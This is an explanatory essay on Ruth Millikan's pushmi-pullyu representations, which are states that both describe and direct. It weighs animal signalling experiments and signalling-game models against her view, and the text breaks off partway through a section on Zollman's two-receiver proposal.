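# Pushmi-pullyu representations: states that describe the world and direct action at once

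## What does it mean to describe and direct at once?

A pushmi-pullyu representation is a single state that both describes how things are and directs what to do about it, rather than two states joined together. The philosopher Ruth Millikan introduced the idea in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) and named it after the two-headed animal in Hugh Lofting's Doctor Dolittle stories. Philosophers usually explain an action by pairing a belief with a desire. For example, someone walks to the kitchen because she wants coffee and believes there is coffee there. Millikan thinks this pairing is a fairly late and sophisticated arrangement, and that simpler animals, and people some of the time, act on single states that do both jobs.

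The distinction between describing and directing goes back to an example in Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A shopper goes round town with a list and buys what is on it, while a detective follows and writes down whatever goes into the basket. The two lists may match word for word, but the shopper and the detective correct mistakes differently. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) presents the contrast, if the list has butter on it and the basket has margarine in it, the shopper changes the basket and the detective changes the list. Millikan retells the story with one list that can serve either as a shopping list or as an inventory.

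Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The inventory is descriptive, or indicative, because it ought to fit the world, and it is true or false. The shopping list is directive, or imperative, because the world ought to fit it, and it is fulfilled or unfulfilled. Beliefs are descriptive and desires are directive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* sorts many other states of mind in the same way, grouping suspecting and expecting with belief, and wishing and hoping with desire. The "satisfaction condition" of a description or directive is whatever would have to be so for the description to be true or the directive to be fulfilled.

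Whether a list is a shopper's instructions or a detective's record of what the shopper buys depends on how people use it. No such people use the states inside an animal, so anyone who wants to find descriptions and directives there has to explain what counts as using a state in either way, and what counts as that use going wrong.

### What a state is for

It is harder to explain how a state can misrepresent. Suppose that a state represents whatever causes it, and that Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Because a fox caused her state, the state represents foxes as well as cats, so Joan has made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) uses this case to show why a purely causal theory leaves no room for error. Millikan avoids this problem by treating misrepresentation as a kind of malfunction, which is possible only for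 something that has a function.

Her term for what a thing is for is its proper function: roughly, the effect that explains why things of its type were reproduced or kept. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a longer version, which she still calls very rough. An item has a proper function F if either of these holds:

- It is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists because they did F.
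- It is the product of a device that has F as its own proper function, and that normally gets F done by making items like this one.

The first condition covers hearts and kidneys, and the second covers one-off items. A chameleon's skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has shown before, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the animal because that is the function of the colour-changing mechanism. Millikan needs this condition for thoughts because many of them are just as new. One of her examples is the belief that persimmons cure mumps.

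On this account, a thing's function depends on its history rather than its present abilities. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has pumping as its function. How often a thing performs its function doesn't matter much either. The eyeblink reflex goes off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye, but its function is still to protect the eye. The account also has an odd implication. If scattered molecules happened to form an exact copy of a living person, the copy's heart would have no proper function, because nothing in its past put it there to pump. Millikan accepts this and compares the copy's heart to fool's gold, which has the marks of gold but isn't gold.

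The philosopher Robert Cummins instead defines a part's function as what it presently contributes to some capacity of the whole system. This notion is useful, as Millikan says, but it only lets a part have the function of doing something it is able to do, so a broken can opener no longer has the function of opening cans. Since Millikan wants an account of function that makes sense of failure, she has good reason to keep defining functions by their history.

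### How each kind of content gets fixed

Teleosemantics is the family of theories that explains content in terms of functions like these. In Millikan's version, a representation always has a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which uses it, and selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. When a beaver notices danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. The first beaver is the producer and the others are the consumers. The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. A frog's visual system produces a signal when something small and dark moves past, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue consumes that signal.

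The splash means danger because danger was near on the past occasions when diving helped beavers, and those occasions help explain why beavers still dive at the sound. When there was no danger, diving wasted energy. Millikan uses "Normal", with a capital N, for the way a consumer did its job on those past occasions, whether or not they were typical. The splash would still mean danger even if most splashes were false alarms, as long as the benefit of escaping real danger outweighed the energy wasted on the other dives.

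Millikan calls a state directive when it has the proper function of guiding its users to bring about its satisfaction condition. She compares such a state to a blueprint. Desires count as directive even though most of them may never be fulfilled, and some, like the desire to square the circle, never could be. They still have the function of bringing about their own fulfilment, just as the blink has the function of protecting the eye.

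Millikan writes that a state is descriptive because of a condition on its users' success, rather than because of its function. Its truth condition is whatever must hold for the users to do their own jobs in the Normal way. Her example is a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The belief can help its owner stay dry, in the way beliefs are meant to help, only if there is an umbrella in the closet, and this requirement makes it a belief about an umbrella in the closet.

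Directive content is an effect that the state has the function of producing, and descriptive content is a circumstance that must already be in place. Marc Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, stresses that the two come from separate facts about a state. One state can therefore have both without contradiction. Millikan also holds that content never exists on its own, with a mood or an attitude added later. It always belongs to a state taken as a description or a directive, and one state can be both.

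### The hen's call

Millikan's first worked example is the call a hen makes to her brood when she finds food. The chicks run to her and eat.

The hen's call is a single sound with two different contents, one directive and one descriptive. The call has a history of bringing chicks to food and so nourishing them, and Millikan assumes that selection has favoured no other effect on chicks. Its function is therefore to get the chicks to come and eat, which makes it a directive with the content "come here now and eat!" The call is also a description, because running to the hen fed the chicks only when there was food where she stood. The chicks are the call's consumers, and this condition on their success gives the call its descriptive content, "here's food now".

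The description and the direction can also fail separately. A hen's food call is false if there is no food where she calls. If there is grain but the chicks stay frozen under a hawk's shadow, the call is true but doesn't bring them to the food.

Millikan's last assumption is that the hen's call connects directly with the chick's movement, without any inference from beliefs and desires. The hen calls from wherever the food is, so the chick's path varies with the food's location. As Millikan puts it, "where the hen finds food, there the chick will go." Her earlier assumptions don't rule out a chick that hears the call, forms the belief that there is food over there, retrieves its desire to eat, works out that it should go over there, and goes.

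Much depends on that assumption and on the earlier one about selection. Millikan calls both reasonable but cites no experiment for either. A chick that reasoned from a belief and a desire would run to the same spot, so we can't tell from the running alone which account is right. The example clarifies what an undivided state would be, but experiments would have to show whether chickens have one.

### Why not a belief plus a desire?

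Millikan argues that the call is a single representation, not a description and a command joined together. An animal can't use a state that only records a fact until it combines it with a goal, or a state that only sets a goal until it combines it with facts. Combining them takes practical inference, the step from what one wants and how things stand to what one should do. The chick can benefit from the call without this ability. Millikan concludes that undivided states are more primitive than purely descriptive or purely directive ones, and so can't be compounds of them.

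The difference also affects what an animal can do. An animal that held "there is food by the barn" and "go and eat" as two joined states could use the fact for other purposes. It could keep a rival away from the barn, or ignore the barn today and remember it in winter. An animal whose only state combines the two can't use the fact separately in this way.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny's terms for this difference are "coupled" and "decoupled". A coupled state's job is to produce a particular response, or a small fixed set of responses, while a decoupled state can help guide many different actions without being tied to any one of them.

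Coupling depends on how tight the connection between describing and directing is, and a coupled state can still have more than one possible outcome. Artiga's example is a rat that presses a lever when a light comes on, but only if it is hungry. There is also evidence that honey bees have a mental map of their surroundings and mark on it the places where other bees have found nectar. Millikan counts such a mark as a pushmi-pullyu representation, even though it looks purely descriptive, if the only thing a bee ever does with it is fly to that place to collect the nectar.

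The argument from practical inference shows that representing pure facts and pure goals requires equipment that undivided states do not need. It does not show that undivided states evolved first. For that, Millikan relies on a general expectation that organisms grow more complex by turning multipurpose structures into specialised ones. Beliefs and desires would then be the specialised descendants of something that did both jobs. This expectation is plausible but unproven.

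The argument also assumes that the undivided state is a representation, when it might be only a trigger. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, raises this problem for directive states in general. When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts, and describing the firing as a command to contract adds nothing to the causal explanation. Ward proposes that a directive state counts as a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours in different circumstances. A pushmi-pullyu state is distinguished by its tight link to one response, so whether it can meet this condition depends on how finely one counts responses. For example, chicks scattered around a yard have to run in different directions to reach the same grain. The state that directs them is coupled to a single response if "going to the food" counts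 as one, but it has the flexibility Ward asks for if each path counts separately.

Millikan extends the idea well beyond hens. Her most obvious cases are other animal signals, such as bird songs, rabbit thumps, the dance of the honey bee and the predator calls of vervet monkeys. She also includes the perception of opportunities for action, such as seeing a thing as graspable, and human intentions, which on her account both predict an action and bring it about. She adds the grasp of social norms ("we don't eat peas with our fingers") and performatives, which are sentences that do what they describe, like a chair's "The meeting is adjourned". Her claims about people are openly speculative, and she qualifies much of what she says about human thought with "probably" or "I suspect". Artiga objects that the category is too broad, because Millikan's definitions would make every representation pushmi-pullyu.

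A proper function does not have to come from genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia article describes versions of the notion on which a state can get its function from learning, conditioning, or even just the retention of some neural structures over others. Training an artificial neural network looks like a process of this kind. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sets out a related view, on which people's history and surroundings help determine what their inner states are about. If this is also true of trained networks, their states could have contents, and some of those states could describe and direct at once. A researcher who tries to separate such a network's goal from its world model (the part that predicts what follows from its actions, regardless of its goal) might then be looking for a division that the network does not have.

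## Do animal signals really do both?

Millikan assumes that the sound of a call leads straight to the hearer's movement. Testing this means changing what the hearer already knows, or what it finds when it looks around, and seeing whether its response changes, because just watching animals respond to calls can't test it. Since about 1980, researchers who study animal behaviour have run many such experiments, mostly by playing recorded calls through loudspeakers.

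Ethologists usually asked a different question, whether any animal calls resemble words, and settled on the notion of "functional reference". Wheeler and Fischer (2012) explain in *Functionally referential signals* that a call is functionally referential if animals give it only in a specific context, such as when an eagle is near, and if hearers respond to it in a specific way even when no eagle is there. The definition is deliberately neutral about the hearer's mind. A call that set off a fixed movement would meet it, and so would a call that made the hearer think of an eagle. Functional reference is therefore not evidence for or against Millikan's view unless we also look at how each experiment worked.

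### Vervet monkeys

Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler described the best-known experiment in *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls* (1980). They spent 14 months with three groups of wild vervet monkeys in Amboseli National Park, Kenya, where the monkeys gave different alarm calls to leopards, martial eagles and pythons. In 88 trials, the team played recorded alarms from a hidden loudspeaker when no predator was around, and filmed the monkeys for ten seconds before and after each call. The table shows the trials with monkeys on the ground, and counts a response in a trial if at least one monkey spent longer on it after the call than before.

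| Alarm played | Trials | Ran into trees | Ran into cover | Looked up | Looked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

Many researchers at the time thought animal calls only expressed how excited the caller was. To test this, the team varied the length of the calls and, in a second set of trials, made them equally loud. The monkeys still responded differently to the three types of call, so the caller's excitement alone doesn't explain their responses.

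Millikan thinks that each vervet call both identifies a kind of predator and directs the right response to it. The results fit this only loosely. Leopard alarms sent a monkey up a tree in fewer than half of the trials. Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, quotes a 2017 passage in which Millikan says the snake call sends other monkeys into the trees, but snake alarms did so in only 2 of 19 trials. They usually made monkeys look at the ground. Millikan's claim about snake calls may be a slip, but it matters because, on Millikan's theory, a call's directive content depends on what the call has actually got monkeys to do.

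The response also depended on where the monkeys were. Eagle alarms sent monkeys on the ground into bushes, and brought monkeys out of a tree in 5 of 17 trials. Millikan can count both as one response, "get out of the eagle's reach", just as she can with chicks that take different paths to the same grain. Her account has more trouble with the fact that monkeys of every age also looked towards the loudspeaker and searched their surroundings, as if they wanted more evidence before doing anything else.

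This checking was even more common when Ducheminsky (2013), in *Alarm calls of vervet monkeys*, repeated the work in South Africa with two larger groups. Sixty-two playbacks of land and aerial predator alarms produced 154 individual responses:

- 94 monkeys looked at the loudspeaker.
- 22 escaped in a way that suited the predator.
- 18 escaped in a way that didn't suit it.
- 20 did nothing visible.

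The first responses to natural alarm calls were similar, with 17 suitable and 15 unsuitable escapes out of 136. Ducheminsky, Henzi and Barrett (2014), in *Responses of vervet monkeys in large troops to terrestrial and aerial predator alarm calls*, suggest that group size and distance may explain the difference from Amboseli. The South African monkeys were about 32 metres from the loudspeaker on average, compared with about 15 metres at Amboseli, and monkeys closer to the caller were more likely to take evasive action. The studies also scored responses differently. At Amboseli a whole trial counted if one monkey ran up a tree, whereas Ducheminsky and colleagues scored each monkey separately, which gives lower rates.

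Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the view that the call leads directly to escape. A monkey that first looks for the caller, and stays put if the caller is far away, seems to be combining the call with other evidence. Millikan could reply that the call's directive is "look out", and that the monkey escapes later because of what it sees. This would preserve the undivided reading, but only by giving the call a much vaguer directive than the one she proposed.

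The psychologists Michael Owren and Drew Rendall hold a third view, that calls work mainly by jolting the hearer's attention and emotions, and that hearers learn from experience what tends to follow. Ducheminsky's video also gives this view some support. About 77% of first responses to the alarms included a startle, a sudden jerk of the body, while none of the looks towards control sounds did. If this view fully explains how calls work, a call may be closer to a trigger than to a representation of either kind. But a startle is compatible with the other views too, since an animal can jump at a sound and also understand it.

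### Food calls

Millikan's example was a hen calling her chicks, but the best experiments on chickens use the calls that males give to hens. Evans and Evans (1999), in *Chicken food calls are functionally referential*, played these calls to hens that were alone. For comparison, they also played ground alarm calls, which sound similar, and contact calls, which chickens give in similar social situations. Only the food calls made the hens look down as chickens do when they are about to feed. The hens did not approach more after food calls than after the other two.

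This last result fits poorly with the idea that a food call means "come here now and eat!" The hens got ready to eat, but nothing specific to the food call brought them closer. The result doesn't refute Millikan's example, because the listeners were hens rather than chicks and a loudspeaker may be a poor substitute for a male holding a worm. But it does show that it's risky to infer a directive from a plausible story about what a call is for.

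In a 2007 follow-up, Christopher and Linda Evans ran half of the tests with hens that had found three kernels of corn before hearing food calls, enough to show that food was around but not to fill them up. Those hens then searched the ground for about 3 seconds, compared with 7.5 seconds for hens that had found nothing, according to Sohn's news report *Chicken talk*. The corn made no difference to how hens responded to alarm calls. The researchers argued that a reflex would have occurred whether or not the hens had found corn. In their view, the call brings food to mind, and a hen that already knows about the food learns less from it. Clay, Smith and Blumstein accept this interpretation in *Food-associated vocalizations in mammals and birds* (2012) and treat chickens as the most convincing case of a food call that refers to food.

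The experiment rules out a reflex that responds only to the sound, but Millikan's account doesn't require one. Suppose the call means "there's food here, find it!" A hen that has just found corn already knows there is food and has already obeyed the instruction to find it. Knowing and having obeyed should each weaken the call's effect, so search times can't show which one is responsible. To separate these explanations, experimenters would have to give hens the information without letting them eat, for example by showing them corn behind glass. If the hens still searched less after the call, that would be better evidence that they keep a record of the food separate from any instruction to look for it.

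Chickens may also be unusual. Clay and colleagues conclude that in most species food calls vary with the caller's excitement, and that hearers often just approach, perhaps as much for company as for food.

### Does the hearer have the predator in mind?

In *Conceptual Semantics in a Nonhuman Primate* (1999), Klaus Zuberbühler, Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth looked for a mental representation that comes between hearing an alarm call and responding to it. They studied wild Diana monkeys in the Taï Forest of Ivory Coast. Females give their own alarm calls when they hear an eagle's shrieks, a leopard's growls, or a male's alarm for either predator. The experimenters played one sound, waited about five minutes, and played a second.

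The females called strongly at an eagle's shrieks after hearing a male's leopard alarm, but much less after hearing his eagle alarm. The same pattern held with the predators reversed. An eagle alarm and an eagle's shriek sound nothing alike, so the females can't just have grown used to a sound. They seem to have kept track of which predator was around.

Stegmann (2018), in *The Content of Animal Signals*, notes that ethologists call such signals "conceptual" or "representational" because they are supposed to work through an inner representation in the receiver. That is a reasonable reading, but the inner representation could itself both describe and direct. Eagle alarms and eagle shrieks have the same cause, and both make a female monkey give eagle alarms. The first sound could start a single state, something like "eagle about, sound the eagle alarm", which is partly spent by the time she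 hears the second. The experiment shows that something lasts between the two sounds, but it doesn't show that the monkey can use the information about the eagle for anything except the usual response.

A later experiment comes closer to showing that. Guinea fowl in the same forest give one alarm call to both leopards and people. Diana monkeys are noisy when they detect a leopard, which hunts by surprise, but keep quiet around people, who hunt with guns. In *Causal Cognition in a Non-Human Primate* (2000), Zuberbühler first led some groups of monkeys to think a leopard was nearby and others to think a person was, and then played the guinea fowl alarm. The groups responded differently to the same sound, depending on which predator had probably caused it. This is good evidence that Diana monkeys can use one sound flexibly. But guinea fowl didn't evolve their alarms to inform monkeys, so on Millikan's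 theory the monkeys are eavesdropping on a sound that isn't a signal addressed to them. They might still respond more directly to one another's calls.

Japanese tits, small woodland birds, have a special alarm call for snakes. In *Alarm Calls Evoke a Visual Search Image of a Predator in Birds* (2018), Toshitaka Suzuki tested what the birds expect to see when they hear it. Suzuki played various calls while pulling a short stick along the ground or up a tree trunk like a snake. Tits approached the stick when they heard snake alarms, but mostly not when they heard other calls. They also ignored the stick when it didn't move like a snake. So the call seems to prepare the bird to see a snake, which it could hardly do if it only triggered a movement.

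Of these results, Suzuki's is the clearest evidence that a call can give its hearer information about what the predator looks like. But it doesn't show that the hearer forms a separate belief, because a person told to "find the snake" would also need to know what snakes look like, and would also take a second look at a wriggling stick. A further test would be whether a tit that has heard the call can use it for something other than finding the snake, such as staying away from that tree an hour later.

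### Predator or urgency?

The calls discussed so far have at least appeared to pick out a kind of thing, but those of California ground squirrels seem to depend more on how little time there is to escape than on what is attacking. The squirrels typically whistle at hawks and chatter at mammals such as coyotes, but they may chatter at a hawk that is still far off and whistle at a mammal that is dangerously close. Ethologists have described urgency-based systems like this in several social rodents. Wheeler and Fischer contrast them with vervet calls, where the type of call stays the same whether or not the predator is an immediate threat.

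On Millikan's account, urgency calls would have some descriptive content, rather than being pure expressions of fear. If running for the burrow has helped only when an attack was imminent, the whistle means that an attack is imminent, and it is false when nothing is coming. The whistle doesn't specify the kind of predator, but the hearer doesn't need to know, because the best response is much the same for all of them. The fact is closely tied to the response, since a squirrel that learns only that it has a second or two to get away can use that information for little else.

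Belding's ground squirrels, a related species, trill at predators on the ground and whistle at predators in the air. Wheeler and Fischer report that playbacks of the two calls affect listeners' heartbeats and stress hormones differently. Each call could therefore put a listener's body into the right state for escape without the listener representing a hawk or a coyote. But the listener might instead represent the predator first, and its body might respond to that representation.

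An alarm call can convey both urgency and the kind of predator, as in the work on meerkats that Clay and colleagues describe. *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences* (November 2025) points out that nobody knows how specific most alarm calls are. A call might mark a particular animal, such as an eagle, or just something overhead or something approaching.

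One recommended way to separate these possibilities is to use objects like drones, and there is already one good example. *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now* (Fischer 2020) describes flying a drone over green monkeys, West African relatives of the vervets. The monkeys had never seen a drone, but they gave calls that closely resembled the vervets' eagle alarms. When the researchers later played the sound of the drone by itself, the monkeys scanned the sky. Fischer concludes that monkeys have little control over which call they produce, but learn quickly and flexibly what sounds mean. On Millikan's theory, the users of a signal fix its content, so the listeners' flexible learning matters most for her.

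Vervet calls became famous as the most word-like animal signals, and people took their functional reference as a sign of sophisticated minds. Wheeler and Fischer argue that the opposite is more likely. If a call occurs in only one context, the hearer can respond well without considering anything else, but if it occurs in many, the hearer has to work out which one applies. So the signals with the neatest descriptive content may also need the least thought, which is roughly what Millikan would expect. However, vervets do seem to consider other things besides the call when they respond.

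### The honey bee's dance

A honey bee that has found good food returns to the hive and dances on the comb. During the "waggle run" she moves forward while shaking her body. The angle of the run from vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and the run lasts longer when the food is further away. Other bees follow the dance and then fly out. The dance is one of Millikan's favourite cases because its angle and duration map both where the nectar is and where the other bees should fly.

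The dispute is over what a recruit learns from the dance. She might get only a flying instruction, such as "go 300 metres, 40 degrees to the right of the sun". Or she might work out which place the dancer has been to and mark it on an inner map of the area. The philosopher Michael Rescorla raises the second possibility as an objection to Millikan in *Millikan on Honeybee Navigation and Communication* (2013). If bees navigate by combining the dance with a map and their current needs, the dance does not lead directly to the flight, and the bee looks more like an animal with separate information and goals. Stegmann cites Rescorla for the more general point that animals may need mental representations before a signal can motivate them to act.

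In the 1980s the biologist James Gould reported what seemed to be striking evidence that bees have mental maps. He trained bees to collect food from a boat in the middle of a lake. When these bees returned to the hive, they danced to signal its location, but hardly any recruits came. When the food was on the far shore, recruits did arrive. Gould suggested that the potential recruits had checked the lake location against their maps and rejected it as an unlikely place for flowers.

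Margaret Wray, Barrett Klein, Heather Mattila and Thomas Seeley tried the experiment again in *Honeybees Do Not Reject Dances for "Implausible" Locations* (2008) and found no sign that recruits discounted dances for the lake. This removes Gould's evidence for maps, but it is only weak evidence against them. A bee could know that a place is in a lake and still go there if she has no reason to doubt the dancer. And if recruits had stayed at home, it might have been because they disliked flying over water.

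Tracking individual bees has been more informative. Joe Riley and colleagues, in *The Flight Paths of Honeybees Recruited by the Waggle Dance* (2005), fitted radar transponders to bees that had followed a dance. They caught some of these bees leaving the hive and released them elsewhere. The displaced bees flew in the direction and for roughly the distance that the dance had indicated, as if they were still starting from the hive, so they headed for a place with no food. This is what we would expect if the dance works as a flying instruction.

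In *Honey Bees Infer Source Location from the Dances of Returning Foragers* (2023), Zhengwei Wang, Randolf Menzel and colleagues repeated the displacement. The recruits again first flew fairly straight in the danced direction. But the release site affected these flights, and the bees' subsequent searches were biased towards the food's real location and away from where the flying instruction alone would have taken them. The team concluded that a recruit gets two messages from the dance, a flying instruction and a location that she can approach from elsewhere in familiar territory.

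Bees that follow a dance can also ignore the location it indicates. In *Informational Conflicts Created by the Waggle Dance* (2008), Christoph Grüter, Sol Balbuena and Walter Farina studied followers that already had a feeding place with the same scent as the dancer's food. In 93% of cases these bees went back to their own place, even after following the dance closely. This is compatible with the dance having directive content, since directives can go unfulfilled, but it shows that bees often act on what they remember instead of on the dance.

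The 2023 results make it harder to treat a mark on the bee's map as undivided, as Millikan does when the bee uses it only to fetch nectar, but they don't rule this out. A displaced bee takes a new route, so the mark isn't tied to one path, but she is still heading for the same food. An earlier finding by Menzel and colleagues, in *A Common Frame of Reference for Learned and Communicated Vectors in Honeybee Navigation* (2011), is a bigger problem for this view. Some of their bees flew directly between a feeding place they remembered and one they had learned about from a dance, without going home first. To do this, a bee has to relate the two places to each other, which is more than following an instruction from the hive. Whether this counts as having a plain fact about where something is depends on how many other uses of the location one requires.

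### Which signals still fit?

The best candidates are probably calls to very young animals. In *Parental Alarm Calls Warn Nestlings about Different Predatory Threats* (2011), Suzuki found that nestling Japanese tits crouch in the nest when their parents give the alarm for crows, and jump out when they give the alarm for snakes. Both responses make sense, since a crow reaches in through the entrance while a snake can get inside. A nestling in a dark hole can't look for the snake and has no time to compare the call with anything else, so it is hard to see what a separate belief about snakes would add. Yet adult tits respond to the same call by searching for the snake and approaching it, so the call may produce a single state that both describes the threat and directs the response in nestlings, but something more complex in adults.

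The urgent whistles of ground squirrels fit nearly as well, though the evidence for a direct link to action is weaker. Chicken food calls may or may not fit, and settling the question requires an experiment that separates the effect of knowing about food from the effect of having found it. For a bee that doesn't know the area, the dance may be little more than a flying instruction with a description built in, but the tracking studies make this account unlikely for experienced foragers.

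Adult vervets and Diana monkeys fit the pushmi-pullyu description worst, although vervets are often the standard example. On Millikan's theory, their calls can still both describe and direct, since leopard calls may have helped monkeys escape in the past, and only when there were leopards. But this doesn't show that the call produces a single state in the hearer that also does both. A monkey that hears the alarm, looks for the caller and then decides whether to run may well represent the threat separately from what to do about it.

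## Can signalling games separate statements from commands?

Animal experiments leave room for argument because nobody knows everything that a monkey has noticed, or everything that its calls have been good for. A signalling game removes that uncertainty. It is a simple mathematical model of communication in which the modeller decides what each party can see, what it can do and what it gains from each outcome. The philosopher David Lewis introduced these games in *Convention* (1969) to explain how signals could get conventional meanings. If the way people or animals use a signal is enough to make it a statement or a command, the difference ought to show up in such a model.

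### Two states, two signals, two acts

In one signalling game, a lookout stands on a cliff above a fishing crew on the beach. A shoal of fish appears on either the east or the west side of the bay, each equally often. Only the lookout can see it, and only the crew can row out to it. The lookout raises a red or a blue flag, and the crew rows east or west. Both get a payoff of 1 if the crew rows to the side where the fish are, and 0 otherwise. Raising a flag doesn't reduce the lookout's payoff, and neither flag has a meaning at the start.

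A sender's rule, s, assigns a signal to each state of the world, and a receiver's rule, r, assigns an act to each signal. In state w, the crew does r(s(w)), and the players' earnings depend on whether that act suits w. The lookout has four possible rules: red for east and blue for west, the reverse, always red, or always blue. The crew also has four. The players always earn 1 under two of the sixteen combinations, always earn 0 under another two, and earn ½ on average under the other twelve.

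Lewis called the two perfect combinations signalling systems. In one, red goes with an eastern shoal and with rowing east, and in the other the colours swap. Neither is better. In the version in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025), the receiver has to use the rewards to learn what the signals mean.

Each signalling system is a strict Nash equilibrium, which means that either player would do worse by changing their rule while the other kept theirs. The game also has four weaker equilibria, in which the lookout always raises the same flag and the crew always rows the same way. The payoff in these is only ½, but neither player can improve it alone, because the crew ignores the flags and the lookout never varies them.

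Lewis assumed that the players were rational and knew a lot about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms dropped those assumptions in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) and showed that natural selection can also produce signalling systems. Planer and Godfrey-Smith, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, point out that any process that keeps successful habits and drops unsuccessful ones, including trial-and-error learning and imitation, works in a broadly similar way.

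Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, describes a simple version of the game in which the players learn. The lookout has an urn for each state, which starts with a red ball and a blue ball. It draws a ball from the urn for the state it sees, raises the flag of that colour and puts the ball back. The crew has an urn for each flag, with balls marked "east" and "west", and chooses a direction in the same way. When the crew finds the fish, each player adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn, which makes that choice more likely next time. After a failure, the urns stay the same. Players who repeat this can reach a signalling system without knowing anything about each other.

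Evolution can be just as effective. In a standard model called the replicator dynamics, a rule spreads through a population if it does better than average. According to Huttegger's *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (2007), a single population almost always reaches a signalling system when there are two equally common states. If one state is more common than the other, or if there are more than two states, mixed populations that communicate only partly or not at all are also possible.

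### Why both readings fit

Suppose the players have settled on red for east. The lookout raises the red flag when, and only when, the fish are in the east, and the crew rows east when, and only when, the flag is red. Because the red flag goes with exactly one state and exactly one act, "The fish are in the east" and "Row east!" both fit its use perfectly.

Anscombe distinguished the shopper's list from the detective's matching one by how each person corrected mistakes, but that test doesn't help here. In urn learning, a success strengthens the lookout's and the crew's habits in the same way, and a failure changes neither. If the crew rows to the wrong side, both players earn 0, whether the lookout raised the wrong flag or the crew responded wrongly to the right one.

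The red flag is a formal counterpart of Millikan's hen call, with the lookout as producer and the crew as consumer. The players keep using the flag because it gets the crew to row east, and rowing east has succeeded only when the fish were there. Huttegger describes the signals in a signalling system as referring to state-act pairs. William Harms, a philosopher who developed Millikan's theory using game theory, says that such signals have "primitive content" because they both track the environment and motivate behaviour. Philosophers disagree about whether such signals have two contents, one, or no particular content. On any of these views, nothing in Lewis's game makes the flag only a statement or only a command.

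The players in Lewis's game also have no reason to use separate signals for facts and orders, because their undivided signals are stable and already give them the best possible result. Statements and commands can only become separate if the situation contains something that Lewis's game leaves out.

### Who has to think?

Lewis suggested that the difference depends on who uses judgement. His best-known example comes from the American Revolution, when the sexton of a Boston church hung lanterns in the belfry to tell Paul Revere how the British troops were coming. Kerr and Scharp (2020), in *The Information in Emotion Communication*, quote two variations on the story. In one, the sexton decides what it would be best for Revere to do and hangs the lanterns that stand for it. In the other, Revere sees the lanterns and does whatever seems best, given what they show about the troops. Lewis counts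 the lanterns as commands if only the sexton uses judgement, and as statements if only Revere does. If both do or neither does, he calls the signals neutral.

Kerr and Scharp object that this test gives every signal in a system the same status, although a system could contain both statements and commands. They also point out that discretion comes in degrees, so the difference between statements and commands should too.

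Huttegger's model avoids the first problem by letting the need for judgement vary with the state of the world. One of the motivating examples is the California ground squirrel. When a predator is close, the squirrel that spots it has to judge what it has seen, but the others have to run as soon as they hear the call. When the predator is still far off, the caller can simply report it, and the listeners have time to work out what to do. The payoffs follow this pattern:

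| State | Sender | Receiver | Right act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (predator close) | Deliberates | Doesn't deliberate | Act 1 |
| 2 (predator far off) | Doesn't deliberate | Deliberates | Act 2 |

Both players earn 1 if they match everything in the row for the current state, and 0 otherwise. "Deliberation" here means any processing of information that leads to an output, so even a cell could deliberate.

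Each player now has sixteen possible rules instead of four, because a rule also specifies when to deliberate. The game has 54 Nash equilibria in which each player sticks to a single rule, but only two are strict. In both, the sender deliberates only in state 1, and the receiver deliberates only when it gets the signal for state 2. The two differ only in which signal stands for which state. By Lewis's test, the signal for state 1 is a command and the signal for state 2 is a statement, so a single code contains both.

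In Huttegger's simulations, every population ended up at one of the two strict equilibria, each about half the time. Huttegger then proved that if the two states are equally likely and every rule is present at the start, a continuously changing population will evolve to one of these equilibria from almost any starting point.

The proof relies on the sender and receiver always getting the same payoff. The average payoff therefore keeps rising for as long as the population is changing, so the population can't cycle. It could still settle somewhere else, but every other resting point is unstable, and only a vanishingly small share of starting points lead to one.

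Huttegger also tried a model that is less strict about who deliberates. If only the wrong player deliberates, both still earn ½ as long as the receiver chooses the right act. About 40% of the simulated populations settled on each of the two codes from the first model. The other 20% or so settled on codes in which the same player always deliberates, which earn ¾ on average. On Lewis's test, every signal in these codes is a statement if that player is the receiver and a command if it is the sender. The distinction between statements and commands matters less when earnings depend less on who deliberates. If deliberation makes no difference to earnings, the model becomes Lewis's original game.

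So selection can produce a code that has both statements and commands in Lewis's sense. But this doesn't explain why there are two kinds of signal, because the payoffs require the sender to think in one state and the receiver to think in the other. The model also gives a deliberating receiver nothing to think about, because each state has only one right act and the signal settles which one it is.

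Chen summarises a related objection that Kevin Zollman made in 2011. In Huttegger's stable codes, each signal still goes with one state and one act, so someone who knew the code could work out both from the signal, whether the sender or the receiver had deliberated. On Millikan's theory, both signals would still describe and direct. A receiver that deliberates does lack the direct link from signal to movement that Millikan describes, but Huttegger deliberately leaves open what happens in between. Real animals' signals are also hard to sort by this test. Huttegger suggests reading the vervets' leopard alarm as a command and their snake alarm as a statement, yet vervets often looked for the caller first, whichever alarm they heard.

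### One code for two receivers

Zollman proposed instead that a statement should settle what the state of the world is but not what the receiver will do, and that a command should settle the act but not the state. This test is all or nothing, but information theory can measure the cases in between.

In a signalling system of Lewis's game, no signal can be only a statement or only a command, because anyone who knows the state also knows the act. Zollman separated the two by adding a second receiver that has to do something different from the first.

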